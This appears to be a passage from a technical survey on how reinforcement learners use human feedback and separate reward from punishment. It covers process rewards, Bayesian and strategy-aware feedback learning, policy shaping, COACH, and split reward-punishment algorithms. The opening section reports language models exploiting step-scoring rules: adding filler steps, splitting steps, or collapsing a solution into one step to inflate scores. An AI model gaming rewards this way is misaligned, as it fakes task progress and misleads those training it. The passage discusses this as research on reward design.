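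*Stop Summation* (2025) identifies summing the scores of individual steps as a main cause of the wrong behaviour, and replaces the sum with the minimum. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 2.3. Adding ten filler sentences that score 0.9 each would raise the total to 11.3, but the minimum would still be 0.6. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this change greatly reduces the problem.

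*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* instead rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the rewards are summed, the later scores cancel, much as potentials do. If a final step follows the three steps, the method drops the final step's score, and the rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, so adding filler after the first step cannot change the total.

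Averaging the scores is less reliable. If one of four steps is wrong, 75% are correct, but splitting the three correct steps into 12 raises this to 92%. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models learned to do this. Under another rule, which divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect score.

Taking the minimum does not prevent every kind of exploitation. A model in *Stop Summation* learned to write its whole solution as a single step when the baseline was unsuitable. In other cases the process reward model gave high scores to meaningless steps, so the researchers added a verifiable reward for the final answer.

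## Treating feedback as a statement about what is correct

A positive cycle traps only a learner that collects praise for its own sake. Suppose an owner says "good dog" whenever a dog moves along the path toward the house. If the dog values praise the way it values food, it does best by walking back and forth to earn more. If it treats praise as evidence of what the owner wants, it concludes that walking toward the house is right and has no reason to go back for more praise.

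Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), describe the second kind of learning with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is a behavior the trainer might be trying to teach, and h is the history of states, actions and feedback. P(π*) is how plausible that behavior was before any feedback. Each remaining factor is the probability that the trainer would have given feedback f to action a in state s if they were teaching π*.

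For example, suppose the dog considers two behaviors equally likely. Behavior A is to walk up the path and enter the house, and behavior B is to walk up to the door and turn back. The owner gives the wrong signal 10% of the time. When the dog takes a step up the path, the owner praises it. That step is right under both behaviors, so the praise has a probability of 0.9 either way, and A stays at 50%. The dog then turns back at the door, and the owner scolds it. The scolding has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so

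P(A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second scolding for the same move would raise this to 98.8%, while praise instead would bring it back to 50%. Praise for walking up the path changes nothing, even if the dog hears it a hundred times.

As in policy-gradient learning, praise and blame have equal and opposite effects here only because there are two possibilities. If exactly one of four actions is right, and all four start out equally likely, praising one raises the probability that it is right from 25% to 75%. Blaming it lowers that probability to about 4% and raises each of the others to about 32%.

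Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people have good reason to treat feedback from each other as information about what is correct. In one example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. Someone who wrote clearly only to earn praise should stop, just as a forager gives up a path that no longer leads to honey. But if the praise was information about good writing, that information is still true after the praise ends, so the student has reason to continue. The student might also continue for a while out of habit, so the example illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

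### How people train virtual dogs

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested which kind of learner people expect. They showed 39 people a three-by-three garden of tiles. A dog was supposed to walk from the lower left corner up two tiles and then right two tiles to the house, staying out of the four flower-bed tiles at the lower right. Each person watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. After each move, the person responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

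The researchers looked at a loop that begins along the correct path, turns off into the flower bed and returns to the start. A trainer who rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one gives four rewards and two punishments, which makes the loop a positive cycle. Of the 39 people, 36 gave net praise around this loop, and the average was +1.20.

Participants seemed to think that dogs care about more than the present moment: 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. This makes it less likely that they overlooked the loop because they thought later praise wouldn't matter, though it doesn't show that they expected a dog to plan for that praise.

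Only 17 people clearly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path whichever way it walked, and five fitted neither group. Twelve of the 17 who rewarded being on the path had mentioned going to the house when the researchers asked about the goal, so misunderstanding does not explain this group's feedback. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that a dog can tell path from flower bed and would understand praise as a comment on the place. Their feedback creates even simpler loops, since the dog can earn rewards by walking up and down the path. It would also mislead a learner that took all praise to mean "that move was right", because these trainers praised walking away from the house.

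In 2019, Ho and colleagues checked whether mixing physical and verbal signals on the slider had affected the results. They gave 40 people a scale with only physical signals (a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only words. In the first group, 36 people gave feedback that contained at least one positive cycle, compared with 35 in the second, so people evidently used the physical signals in much the same way as words.

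#### Teaching one dog over time

A trainer who at first praises every correct step might stop once the dog has learned the task, which would remove the net praise for walking the loop. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog for eight days. The dog's moves were the same for everyone. It improved over five days, performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. This time 24 of the 37 gave net praise around the loop, and the average fell to +0.67.

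In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues repeated this with seven perfect days instead of two. The average for the loop was then +0.19, not distinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had also fallen, but not to zero. They point out that other loops may have remained, and that a trainer who wanted to remove this one could have made its total clearly negative. Still, the result weakens the claim that people never correct such loops, since some trainers seem to have been weaning the dog off rewards.

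#### Teaching live algorithms

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments in which the learner responded to the feedback. Each had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Four algorithms maximized reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead with a map of the garden. One algorithm in each pair started with optimistic estimates. The remaining two algorithms used Bayes' rule to infer the target behavior. Training lasted ten "days" of at most ten steps each.

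In the first experiment, the dogs made a random move 20% of the time. People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but taught the whole task only to the two that used Bayes' rule. The others kept collecting praise on the path without entering the house. The Bayesian learners also did significantly better in the other two experiments. In the second, the dogs made no random moves. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

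In simulations, all six reward-maximizing algorithms learned the task from a trainer who punished entering the flower bed or walking backward and gave a reward only at the house. But human trainers did not switch to this strategy when an algorithm exploited their feedback. In the first experiment, they praised the planning algorithms slightly more than the ones that learned by trial and error. Algorithms that were better at maximizing reward tended to be worse at learning what their trainers wanted.

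One of the two Bayesian learners started by giving equal weight to all 2,592 possible policies. The other considered only the 398 that made sense if each tile was good, bad or neutral. The second learned more slowly because it first treated the praise as evidence that the path itself was valuable, and then had to learn that only the house mattered.

### Why some reward learners are easy to teach

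Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, found that people can teach Q-learning programs fairly well if the discount factor is low and the learning rate is high. The learner was a dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and it had to learn to go right from every tile. The dog started on the tile next to the door and returned to that tile each time it went through. The trainer therefore had to drive it to the far end first, for instance by punishing the correct move, and could then teach it to go right.

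Each participant trained up to three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog, and could see each dog's current preferences on screen. Some could also preview how their feedback would change those preferences. The preview had no significant effect on success, and the ranges in the table include results with and without it.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
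| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signaling, adds up feedback for each action | 30–33% |
| Action-signaling, averages feedback for each action | 26–27% |

This seems to contradict the earlier results, in which learners that treat feedback as a sign of whether an action was right (action-signaling learners) did worse than a short-sighted Q-learning program. But Chuang and colleagues show that these learners are variants of Q-learning. The one that averages feedback is identical to Q-learning with γ = 0 and a learning rate that shrinks with every visit.

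The remaining difference is therefore how quickly the learner forgets. Suppose a trainer punishes a move once to drive the dog away from the door and later praises it once. With a learning rate of 0.9, the Q-learning program's estimate goes from 0 to −0.9 and then to +0.81, so it now favors the move. Both action-signaling learners return to 0 because they count the two signals equally. Remembering every signal is a disadvantage when the trainer has to reverse earlier feedback, but not in the garden, where the right move never changes.

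Both sets of results, like Knox and Stone's experiments with the simulated frog, fit the view that people's feedback is mainly about the current action, so learners that add up later praise do badly. The results don't show whether people mean "that was correct" or assume a short-sighted learner that seeks the next reward. Testing each combination of discount factor and learning rate in both tasks would show how far these two settings explain the difference.

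Chuang's task is also a problem for the strictest version of the communication hypothesis. A trainer who punishes the correct move to make the dog explore is using punishment to change the dog's behavior rather than to tell it that the move was wrong. At least some people can do this, although even the best group succeeded only half the time and took about twice as many steps as an ideal trainer.

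### Punishment that costs nothing

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as they convey a message. If punishment works only as an incentive, a harmless one should have little effect. An earlier summary of this research, *Punishment*, adds that people sometimes prefer harmless punishments. They also expect a punishment to teach more when its message is easier to work out. These results are about people's expectations, and a harmless punishment might still be less effective in practice.

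The message seems to matter to the punisher too. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood why they were punished. They also describe a "praise/criticism paradox", in which students usually take praise as a good sign, but if they believe the teacher already knows their ability, praise can seem discouraging and criticism encouraging. A fixed reward of +1 or −1 cannot represent this, because the meaning of praise or criticism depends on what the teacher believes.

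What people learn from punishment also depends on who gives it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a study in which people read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. Their earlier beliefs about the authority and the act affected how much they changed their minds about both. The Bayesian rule can allow for this if the learner is also uncertain about the trainer. A surprising punishment may then be evidence that the trainer is biased rather than that the act was wrong.

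However, incentives and messages are not entirely separate. Ho and colleagues note that if rewards were arbitrary signals, a shock could mean "correct" as easily as a biscuit could. Biscuits presumably mean "correct" because dogs like them. The experiments also tested teachers rather than learners, so they don't show whether real dogs and children interpret feedback as their trainers intend.

### Working out what silence means

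Researchers have built several algorithms that treat feedback as evidence or advice instead of a reward to add up. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced one called SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. It uses the trainer's silence as well as praise and blame, and assumes that the trainer responds to each action in two stages:

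1. The trainer judges whether the action was right and makes a mistake with probability ε.
2. If the action seemed right, the trainer gives praise, or stays silent with probability μ₊. If it seemed wrong, the trainer gives blame, or stays silent with probability μ₋.

For an action that really was right, the probabilities are

- praise: (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊)
- blame: ε(1 − μ₋)
- silence: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

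For a wrong action, ε and 1 − ε are swapped. For each candidate policy, SABL multiplies these probabilities over the whole history, then chooses the policy that makes the history most likely.

The next table shows what silence means for three kinds of trainer if ε is 10%.

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both praise and blame | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
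| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% |
| Mostly blames | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% |

The first trainer's silence gives no information about whether an action was right. A trainer who mostly praises is more than four times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one, and the reverse is true of a trainer who mostly blames. Explicit praise means the same thing from all three trainers, because each is nine times as likely to give it after a right action as after a wrong one.

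Loftin and colleagues sorted the trainers in their experiments by these strategies and counted 93 who usually responded to both right and wrong actions, 125 who mostly praised, 6 who mostly blamed and 3 who rarely responded. The total is 227, but only 169 people took part, so the figures are probably for training sessions rather than individuals. In more than half of the cases, the trainer mostly praised, so silence was a sign of disapproval.

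The trainer's strategy is usually unknown, so the researchers added a version called I-SABL that infers it. If explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, the program can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. The program alternates between estimating the strategy and estimating the policy until the two estimates are consistent.

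To test this, people trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats came from 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each. The researchers compared SABL with two programs that treated feedback as a number. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as a reward of 0, as Cobot did. The dog learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. In a second experiment, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL probably did worse than in the first experiment because the participants were different, with the second experiment recruiting only from dog-training forums. Many people also quit before fully training one dog.

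The researchers then simulated trainers in a larger task with 192 possible policies, in which a program had to find a goal and avoid certain obstacles. The table shows the average number of steps the program took to identify the right policy.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting both | SABL expecting mostly praise | SABL expecting mostly blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
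| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly blames | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

SABL fails when it assumes the wrong meaning for silence. If it assumes the trainer will blame mistakes but the trainer only praises, it treats the silence after each mistake as approval. With the right assumption, a trainer who mostly blames needed to send only about 11 explicit messages, because SABL treated every silence as confirmation. These trainers were simulated and behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, but real trainers may not.

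#### When to treat silence as approval

Cederborg and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using recorded games of Pac-Man. The learning program scored higher when it treated silence as approval, even when the trainers had been told that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. But the experimenters had played the recorded games, and their moves were better than random. Even without any feedback from trainers, marking every recorded move "good" worked better than marking every one "bad".

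The two findings are compatible because the meaning of silence also depends on how good the player already is. Suppose exactly one of four moves is right and the trainer mostly praises. For a beginner who moves at random, silence lowers the probability that the move was right from 25% to 7%. For a player who is right 80% of the time, the probability falls from 80% to 47%. If the other three moves are equally likely to be right, each has only an 18% chance, so copying the move the trainer ignored is still the program's best choice.

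### Turning praise and blame into a probability

Policy shaping combines human feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced it as a way to use feedback as direct labels on actions. The method counts how often the trainer has praised an action in a given state, subtracts how often the trainer has blamed it, and calls the difference Δ. The probability that the action is good is then

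P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the probability that any one judgment is correct. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for their human trainers. An action with no feedback has a probability of 50%, one praise raises it to 70%, two to 84% and three to 93%. One blame lowers it to 30%, and equal numbers of each bring it back to 50%.

The program multiplies this probability by the probability Q-learning gives the action, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose Q-learning would go left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the trainer has praised "right" twice. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for right, so the program now goes right 53% of the time. The feedback affects which actions the program tries, but Q-learning still updates its table using only the game's rewards, so praise cannot make a loop look valuable.

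Cederborg and colleagues compared their volunteers with a simulated expert whose feedback was based on one policy that always won. They expected the expert to be the better teacher, but the program scored an average of 18 points more on one board and 41 more on the other when it learned from the volunteers. The expert marked every move that differed from its policy as wrong, including moves that would have won another way, whereas the volunteers approved of several good strategies. An algorithm that assumes a single correct behavior could also treat good alternatives as mistakes.

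Policy shaping also treats repeated judgments as independent. A trainer who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, but after ten mistaken praises the formula gives the move a 99.98% probability of being correct. The counts also provide no information about states where the trainer has given no feedback, which is a serious limitation in large tasks. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalizes from earlier feedback. Their method matched or beat other methods on average, but only in simulation.

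A NeurIPS reviewer of the original paper objected that counting right and wrong labels in effect turns them back into values. This is fair as a point about the form of the data, since the method still reduces everything a trainer has said about an action to one number. However, the method never adds up the feedback for successive actions, so it avoids positive cycles.

### Feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behavior

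SABL and policy shaping assume that a trainer's approval of an action depends only on the action and the situation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that it also depends on how the learner has behaved before. They had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route.

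People rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to +50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good. So people praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. The previously good dog, which had become worse, did not receive the harshest feedback, although it should have if people responded only to change. The difference between its average and that of the previously acceptable dog was not significant.

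The researchers concluded that the advantage models human feedback better than a fixed reward does. To see why, suppose three actions in a state have values of 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of each action depends on what the learner currently does in that state.

| Learner's current behavior | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
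| Always takes the worst action | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each a third of the time | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best action | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Praise for the best action falls to zero as the learner adopts it. The middle action brings praise when the learner is performing poorly and blame when it is performing well. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers use both patterns deliberately, rewarding a rough attempt at first and later only a better one.

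Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback in place of the return in the policy-gradient rule. The program repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action according to the current policy.
2. Match any feedback to the action the program took a fraction of a second earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
3. Spread the feedback over the actions before that one, with less weight on older ones.
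4. Make those actions more likely after praise and less likely after blame. If the trainer is silent, leave the policy unchanged.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. Giving no feedback does not make the policy worse, so a trainer can stop praising a behavior once the learner has mastered it.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a small grid with a goal and some cells to avoid. Simulated trainers gave three kinds of feedback.

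| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalty in the cells to avoid | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly without step 3 |
| Praise for every correct action | Got caught in loops | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The advantage | Mostly did poorly; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

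Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH performed best overall because it could also learn from goal rewards once it could spread feedback over earlier actions, though it learned from them more slowly than Q-learning did.

The researchers also used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball or going back and forth between two objects. Each behavior took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned three of the five but tended to forget. In one test with TAMER, the researchers used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and later gave it a single weaker reward for staying. This lowered TAMER's estimate of how much praise staying would earn, so the robot moved forward. But a co-author of the paper trained the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how COACH would work with ordinary people.

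The first of COACH's two main weaknesses is that its guarantee requires the trainer to know how the learner currently behaves and to stop praising what it has mastered. People can judge current behavior quite well. In the experiments with a single dog, Ho and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.95 between people's ratings of the dog's ability and its true ability, but only 0.44 for day-to-day improvement. People were also slow to stop praising. After seven perfect days, they still rated correct steps along the path at about +0.4, when the advantage would be zero. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy than to how programs learn from it.

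The second weakness comes from spreading feedback over earlier actions. Each action gets credit for the praise that follows it, and the decay rate works like a discount factor. If the decay is slow and the trainer praises every correct step, positive cycles can return. MacGlashan and colleagues used a very slow decay only for an especially strong reward, which the trainer could save for a whole sequence of good actions.

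### More recent work

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central contribution of this family of methods is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. The paper classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted approval. Policy shaping and COACH belong to a different category because policy shaping acts directly on the policy and COACH acts on the gradient that updates it.

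Feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior also goes out of date. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) discusses this problem in D-COACH, a different algorithm despite its name, in which a teacher says which way to adjust an action. "Further left" is good advice when a robot arm is too far right, but bad advice once the arm has moved past the target. D-COACH therefore learns only from recent corrections, which makes learning less efficient and overfits the policy to the latest attempts. A later version, BD-COACH, can keep using older data because it trains a second model to predict how the teacher would correct the robot's action in each state.

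## Learning separately from reward and punishment

A program can estimate future gains and future losses separately instead of adding them together. Splitting the reward does not by itself change the total return. Suppose a robot follows a fixed route, bumps into a wall at the second step for a reward of −1, and reaches its goal at the third for +5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the gains are worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and the losses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The difference is 3.15, which is the ordinary return. The same holds when outcomes depend on chance, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages.

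Separating reward from punishment matters only if the program treats them differently. It can learn from them at different rates, discount them differently, or assume different future actions when it estimates each one. For example, if a robot uses a discount factor of 0.99 for rewards and 0.9 for punishments, a goal 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, while a collision 20 steps away keeps only 12% of its penalty. The robot therefore plans far ahead for the goal but reacts mainly to nearby walls.

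### Different learning rates for good and bad surprises

Unequal learning rates need only one estimate, V. After each reward r, the program applies one of two rates to the surprise, r − V:

V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if the reward is better than expected

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if the reward is worse than expected

Suppose an action earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 raises the estimate by α⁺(1 − V), and a reward of 0 lowers it by α⁻V. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

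α⁺p(1 − V) = α⁻(1 − p)V

V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

With equal learning rates, V equals the true average, p. With p = 0.5, α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1, V is instead 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. More experience does not correct this error, because the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.75. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* calls a larger learning rate for good outcomes a positivity bias.

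The bias affects only uncertain outcomes. If an action always earns 0.6, the surprises shrink to zero and the estimate settles at 0.6 whatever the rates are. A learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 therefore prefers the coin toss to a certain 0.6. With the rates swapped, it values the coin toss at 0.25 and prefers a certain 0.3. People seem to differ in a similar way. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 experiment in which people with a larger rate for bad surprises avoided risk, and people with a larger rate for good surprises sought it.

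Engineers can use this effect to make a program cautious. One method multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ is a number between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the program learns as usual, and as κ approaches 1 its estimate approaches the worst possible outcome. With values in between, the program is cautious but doesn't plan only for the worst case. An older approach applies an exponential function to the whole return, but that gives no obvious rule for learning from one step at a time.

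*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* passes each surprise through a curve instead of multiplying it by one of two numbers. With suitable curves, the program behaves much as people do according to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. For example, its attitude to risk can differ between gains and losses.

#### Learning the whole range of outcomes

A program can also keep many estimates, each with its own pair of rates. Suppose it keeps nine, with α⁺ making up 10% of the two rates combined in the first, 20% in the second, and so on up to 90%. For the coin toss between 1 and 0, the estimates settle around 0.1, 0.2, and so on through 0.9. For a guaranteed reward of 0.5, all nine settle at 0.5. Both actions have the same average reward, but the spread of the estimates shows which one is risky.

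If the program ignores the size of each surprise, the estimates become percentiles. Suppose an estimate rises by a small fixed amount after a better outcome and falls by a third of that amount after a worse one. It stops drifting at the 75th percentile, where worse outcomes are three times as common as better ones. Researchers call this kind of learning distributional reinforcement learning. With it, a program designed to avoid risk could choose the action with the highest 10th percentile instead of the highest average.

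### Learning the best and worst cases in parallel

In ordinary Q-learning, as in Sophie's kitchen, punishment often doesn't propagate back to earlier actions. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that does propagate it back.

MaxPain stores two estimates for each action. One is the reward to expect if the learner takes the most rewarding actions from then on, learned only from positive rewards. The other is the punishment to expect if it takes the most harmful actions from then on, learned only from negative rewards. MaxPain chooses actions by scaling and combining the two estimates, which favors actions with a large possible gain and a small possible loss. Elfwing and Seymour tested it in a grid world and a delayed version of the mountain car task. They report much better early learning and exploration,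 and safer behavior.

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) illustrates what the worst-case estimate adds, using a U-shaped maze and a discount factor of 0.9. Hitting a wall gives a reward of −0.1, and everything else, including reaching the goal, gives 0. Under the usual rule, every cell has a value of 0, because the robot can always avoid the walls from then on.

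Under the worst-case rule, a cell beside a wall is valued as if the robot will keep hitting the wall forever, for a total of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. A cell one move farther away has a value of 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and the next has −0.81. Because the values are less negative farther from a wall, a robot that picks the least bad action keeps its distance. With the usual rule, the robot reacts only one step before a collision.

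In a single run of trial-and-error learning in the maze, the robot wandered randomly under the usual rule. Under the worst-case rule, it found the goal quickly at first but later spent long periods in two safe cells. Staying there was reasonable because reaching the goal earned nothing, but it also shows why the punishment estimate needs to be paired with a reward estimate.

A drawback of the map is that it does not measure how likely a collision is. A value of −1 is what the robot would receive if it deliberately kept hitting the wall forever, so a narrow corridor would get the lowest possible value even if the robot could drive through it safely every time.

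Wang and Uchibe then tested a version with neural networks on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. Reaching the goal earned +5 and each collision −0.5. At each moment, the program followed whichever was larger in magnitude, its reward estimate or its punishment estimate. Because a robot that avoids walls gathers little experience of hitting them, they also sorted its experiences into separate memories for the reward and punishment parts. This improved performance over a single shared memory.

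They report better overall navigation than earlier methods, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward because the discount factors also differed. The standard single-reward methods used 0.9, while the split methods used 0.99 for gains and 0.9 for losses. Part of the advantage may have come from looking farther ahead for the goal.

### When each part assumes its own best action

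*A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced Split Q-learning, which also stores one table for gains and one for losses. It adds the two entries for each action and usually takes the action with the highest total. Four settings control how much new outcomes count in each table and how quickly old ones lose their influence.

Unlike MaxPain, split Q-learning updates both tables as if the agent will take the best next action, but the best action can differ between the tables. If the next state offers a risky action that brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, and a safe action that brings neither, the reward table is updated as if the agent will take the risky action, and the punishment table as if it will take the safe one.

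| Method | Gains | Losses | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0 (safe action) | 0 (safe action) | 0 |
| Split Q-learning | 10 (risky action) | 0 (safe action) | 10 |
| MaxPain, with equal weights | 10 (risky action) | −20 (risky action) | −10 |

Split Q-learning values the state at 10, although no action there is worth more than 0. Adding the best gain to the smallest loss can make the value too high but never too low, because the sum is always at least the value of the best single action. MaxPain values the state at −10, which is too low because the learner could take the safe action.

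Lin and colleagues compared the algorithms in 100 simple choice tasks with randomly generated rewards. Ordinary Q-learning beat split Q-learning in 63 of the tasks and a second version of split Q-learning in 54. MaxPain beat ordinary Q-learning in 53 and the first version of split Q-learning in 74. Their abstract's claim that the split methods consistently outperform Q-learning on simulated tasks therefore applies only to particular reward distributions.

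Split Q-learning did better in Pac-Man, outscoring ordinary Q-learning both with fixed rewards and in three versions where the rewards kept changing. In one of these, the researchers randomly decided every ten games whether to turn rewards into penalties and vice versa. MaxPain did poorly, but the two groups may not have tested the same algorithm. Lin and colleagues describe MaxPain as using the combined estimates to pick the best and worst future actions, whereas Wang and Uchibe describe it as using separate estimates.

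Lin and colleagues also chose settings that loosely imitate psychiatric and neurological conditions. A "chronic pain" version, which remembered losses better than gains, hid from the ghosts in a corner of the Pac-Man maze and ignored nearby pellets. The same version earned the most in one form of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money on average. Remembering losses helped there because the bad decks also paid the largest wins. Lin and colleagues caution that these versions do not capture all aspects of the conditions they are named after.

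### Different discounting for gains and losses

People and animals often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, but reverse this preference if both rewards are moved further into the future. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal, because each extra step shrinks both rewards by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it by multiplying a reward k steps away by 1/(1 + κk), where κ now sets how steeply value falls. At κ = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away keeps half its value, compared with 37% under ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99.

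*Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (Kobayashi, 2021) separates rewards from punishments to make hyperbolic discounting workable. The method approximates hyperbolic discounting one step at a time, with a discount factor that depends on the ratio of the current value to recent rewards. If the value and the rewards have opposite signs, the discount factor can exceed 1, so that later rewards count for more than earlier ones. Kobayashi avoids this by storing separate values for rewards and punishments and recording both as positive amounts. The paper does not specify how the program combines the two values to choose an action.

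Kobayashi ran 50 trials per method on two standard control tasks. Hyperbolic discounting did better than a fixed γ of 0.99 in CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, but worse in Acrobot, which requires swinging up a jointed arm. Fixed discount factors set to the averages from the hyperbolic version did worst in both tasks, so varying the discount factor from moment to moment probably helped.

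The program discounted punishments less than rewards in CartPole, as people tend to do with losses and gains, but it discounted rewards less in Acrobot. CartPole gives steady rewards and occasional punishments, while Acrobot gives steady punishments and an occasional reward. Infrequent signals vary more, which raises their discount factor in this method. The asymmetry therefore came from how often each signal arrived, not from whether it was a reward or a punishment.

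### Letting the two parts influence each other

In most of these methods, the two parts learn independently and meet only when the program chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connect them during learning. Their program, klDMP, has one network for reward and one for punishment, both fed by the same camera and distance sensor data. Each network stores the values of actions and a policy. The reward-seeking policy π⁺ starts from the probabilities of the pain-avoiding policy π_safe:

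π⁺(a | s) ∝ π_safe(a | s) × exp[ηQ⁺(s, a)]

Suppose the pain-avoiding policy would take a shortcut 20% of the time and a detour 80% of the time, and the reward estimates favor the shortcut by 3 to 1. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the shortcut and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the detour, so the reward-seeking policy takes the shortcut 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%, of the time. The program builds the pain-avoiding policy from the reward-seeking one in the same way. It also uses these policies when it carries values back from later states, so a dangerous passage can make the goal behind it look less valuable.

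Early in training, poor estimates can make a policy overconfident, and that policy can then mislead the other part. Wang and Uchibe reduce this risk by mixing each policy with a random one before the other part uses it.

They compared klDMP with their 2024 method and two single-reward methods in the same three mazes, with five runs each. DQN, one of the single-reward methods, took the longest routes and had the most collisions. The 2024 method reduced collisions quickly but was inconsistent in the hardest maze. klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, but then its collision rates were steadier and its routes were competitive in length.

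This is modest evidence for connecting the two parts. Wang and Uchibe tuned the new method's main settings in this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. The connection was also weak at the settings they chose, η = 1,000 and policies that were 60% random. With five actions, each action then had a probability of at least 12%, so the pain-avoiding policy could lower the value carried back at each step by at most about 0.002, compared with 5 for the goal. These reductions can add up over a long route, but they would mostly affect choices between actions that are nearly equal.

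### Whether people learn more from good outcomes

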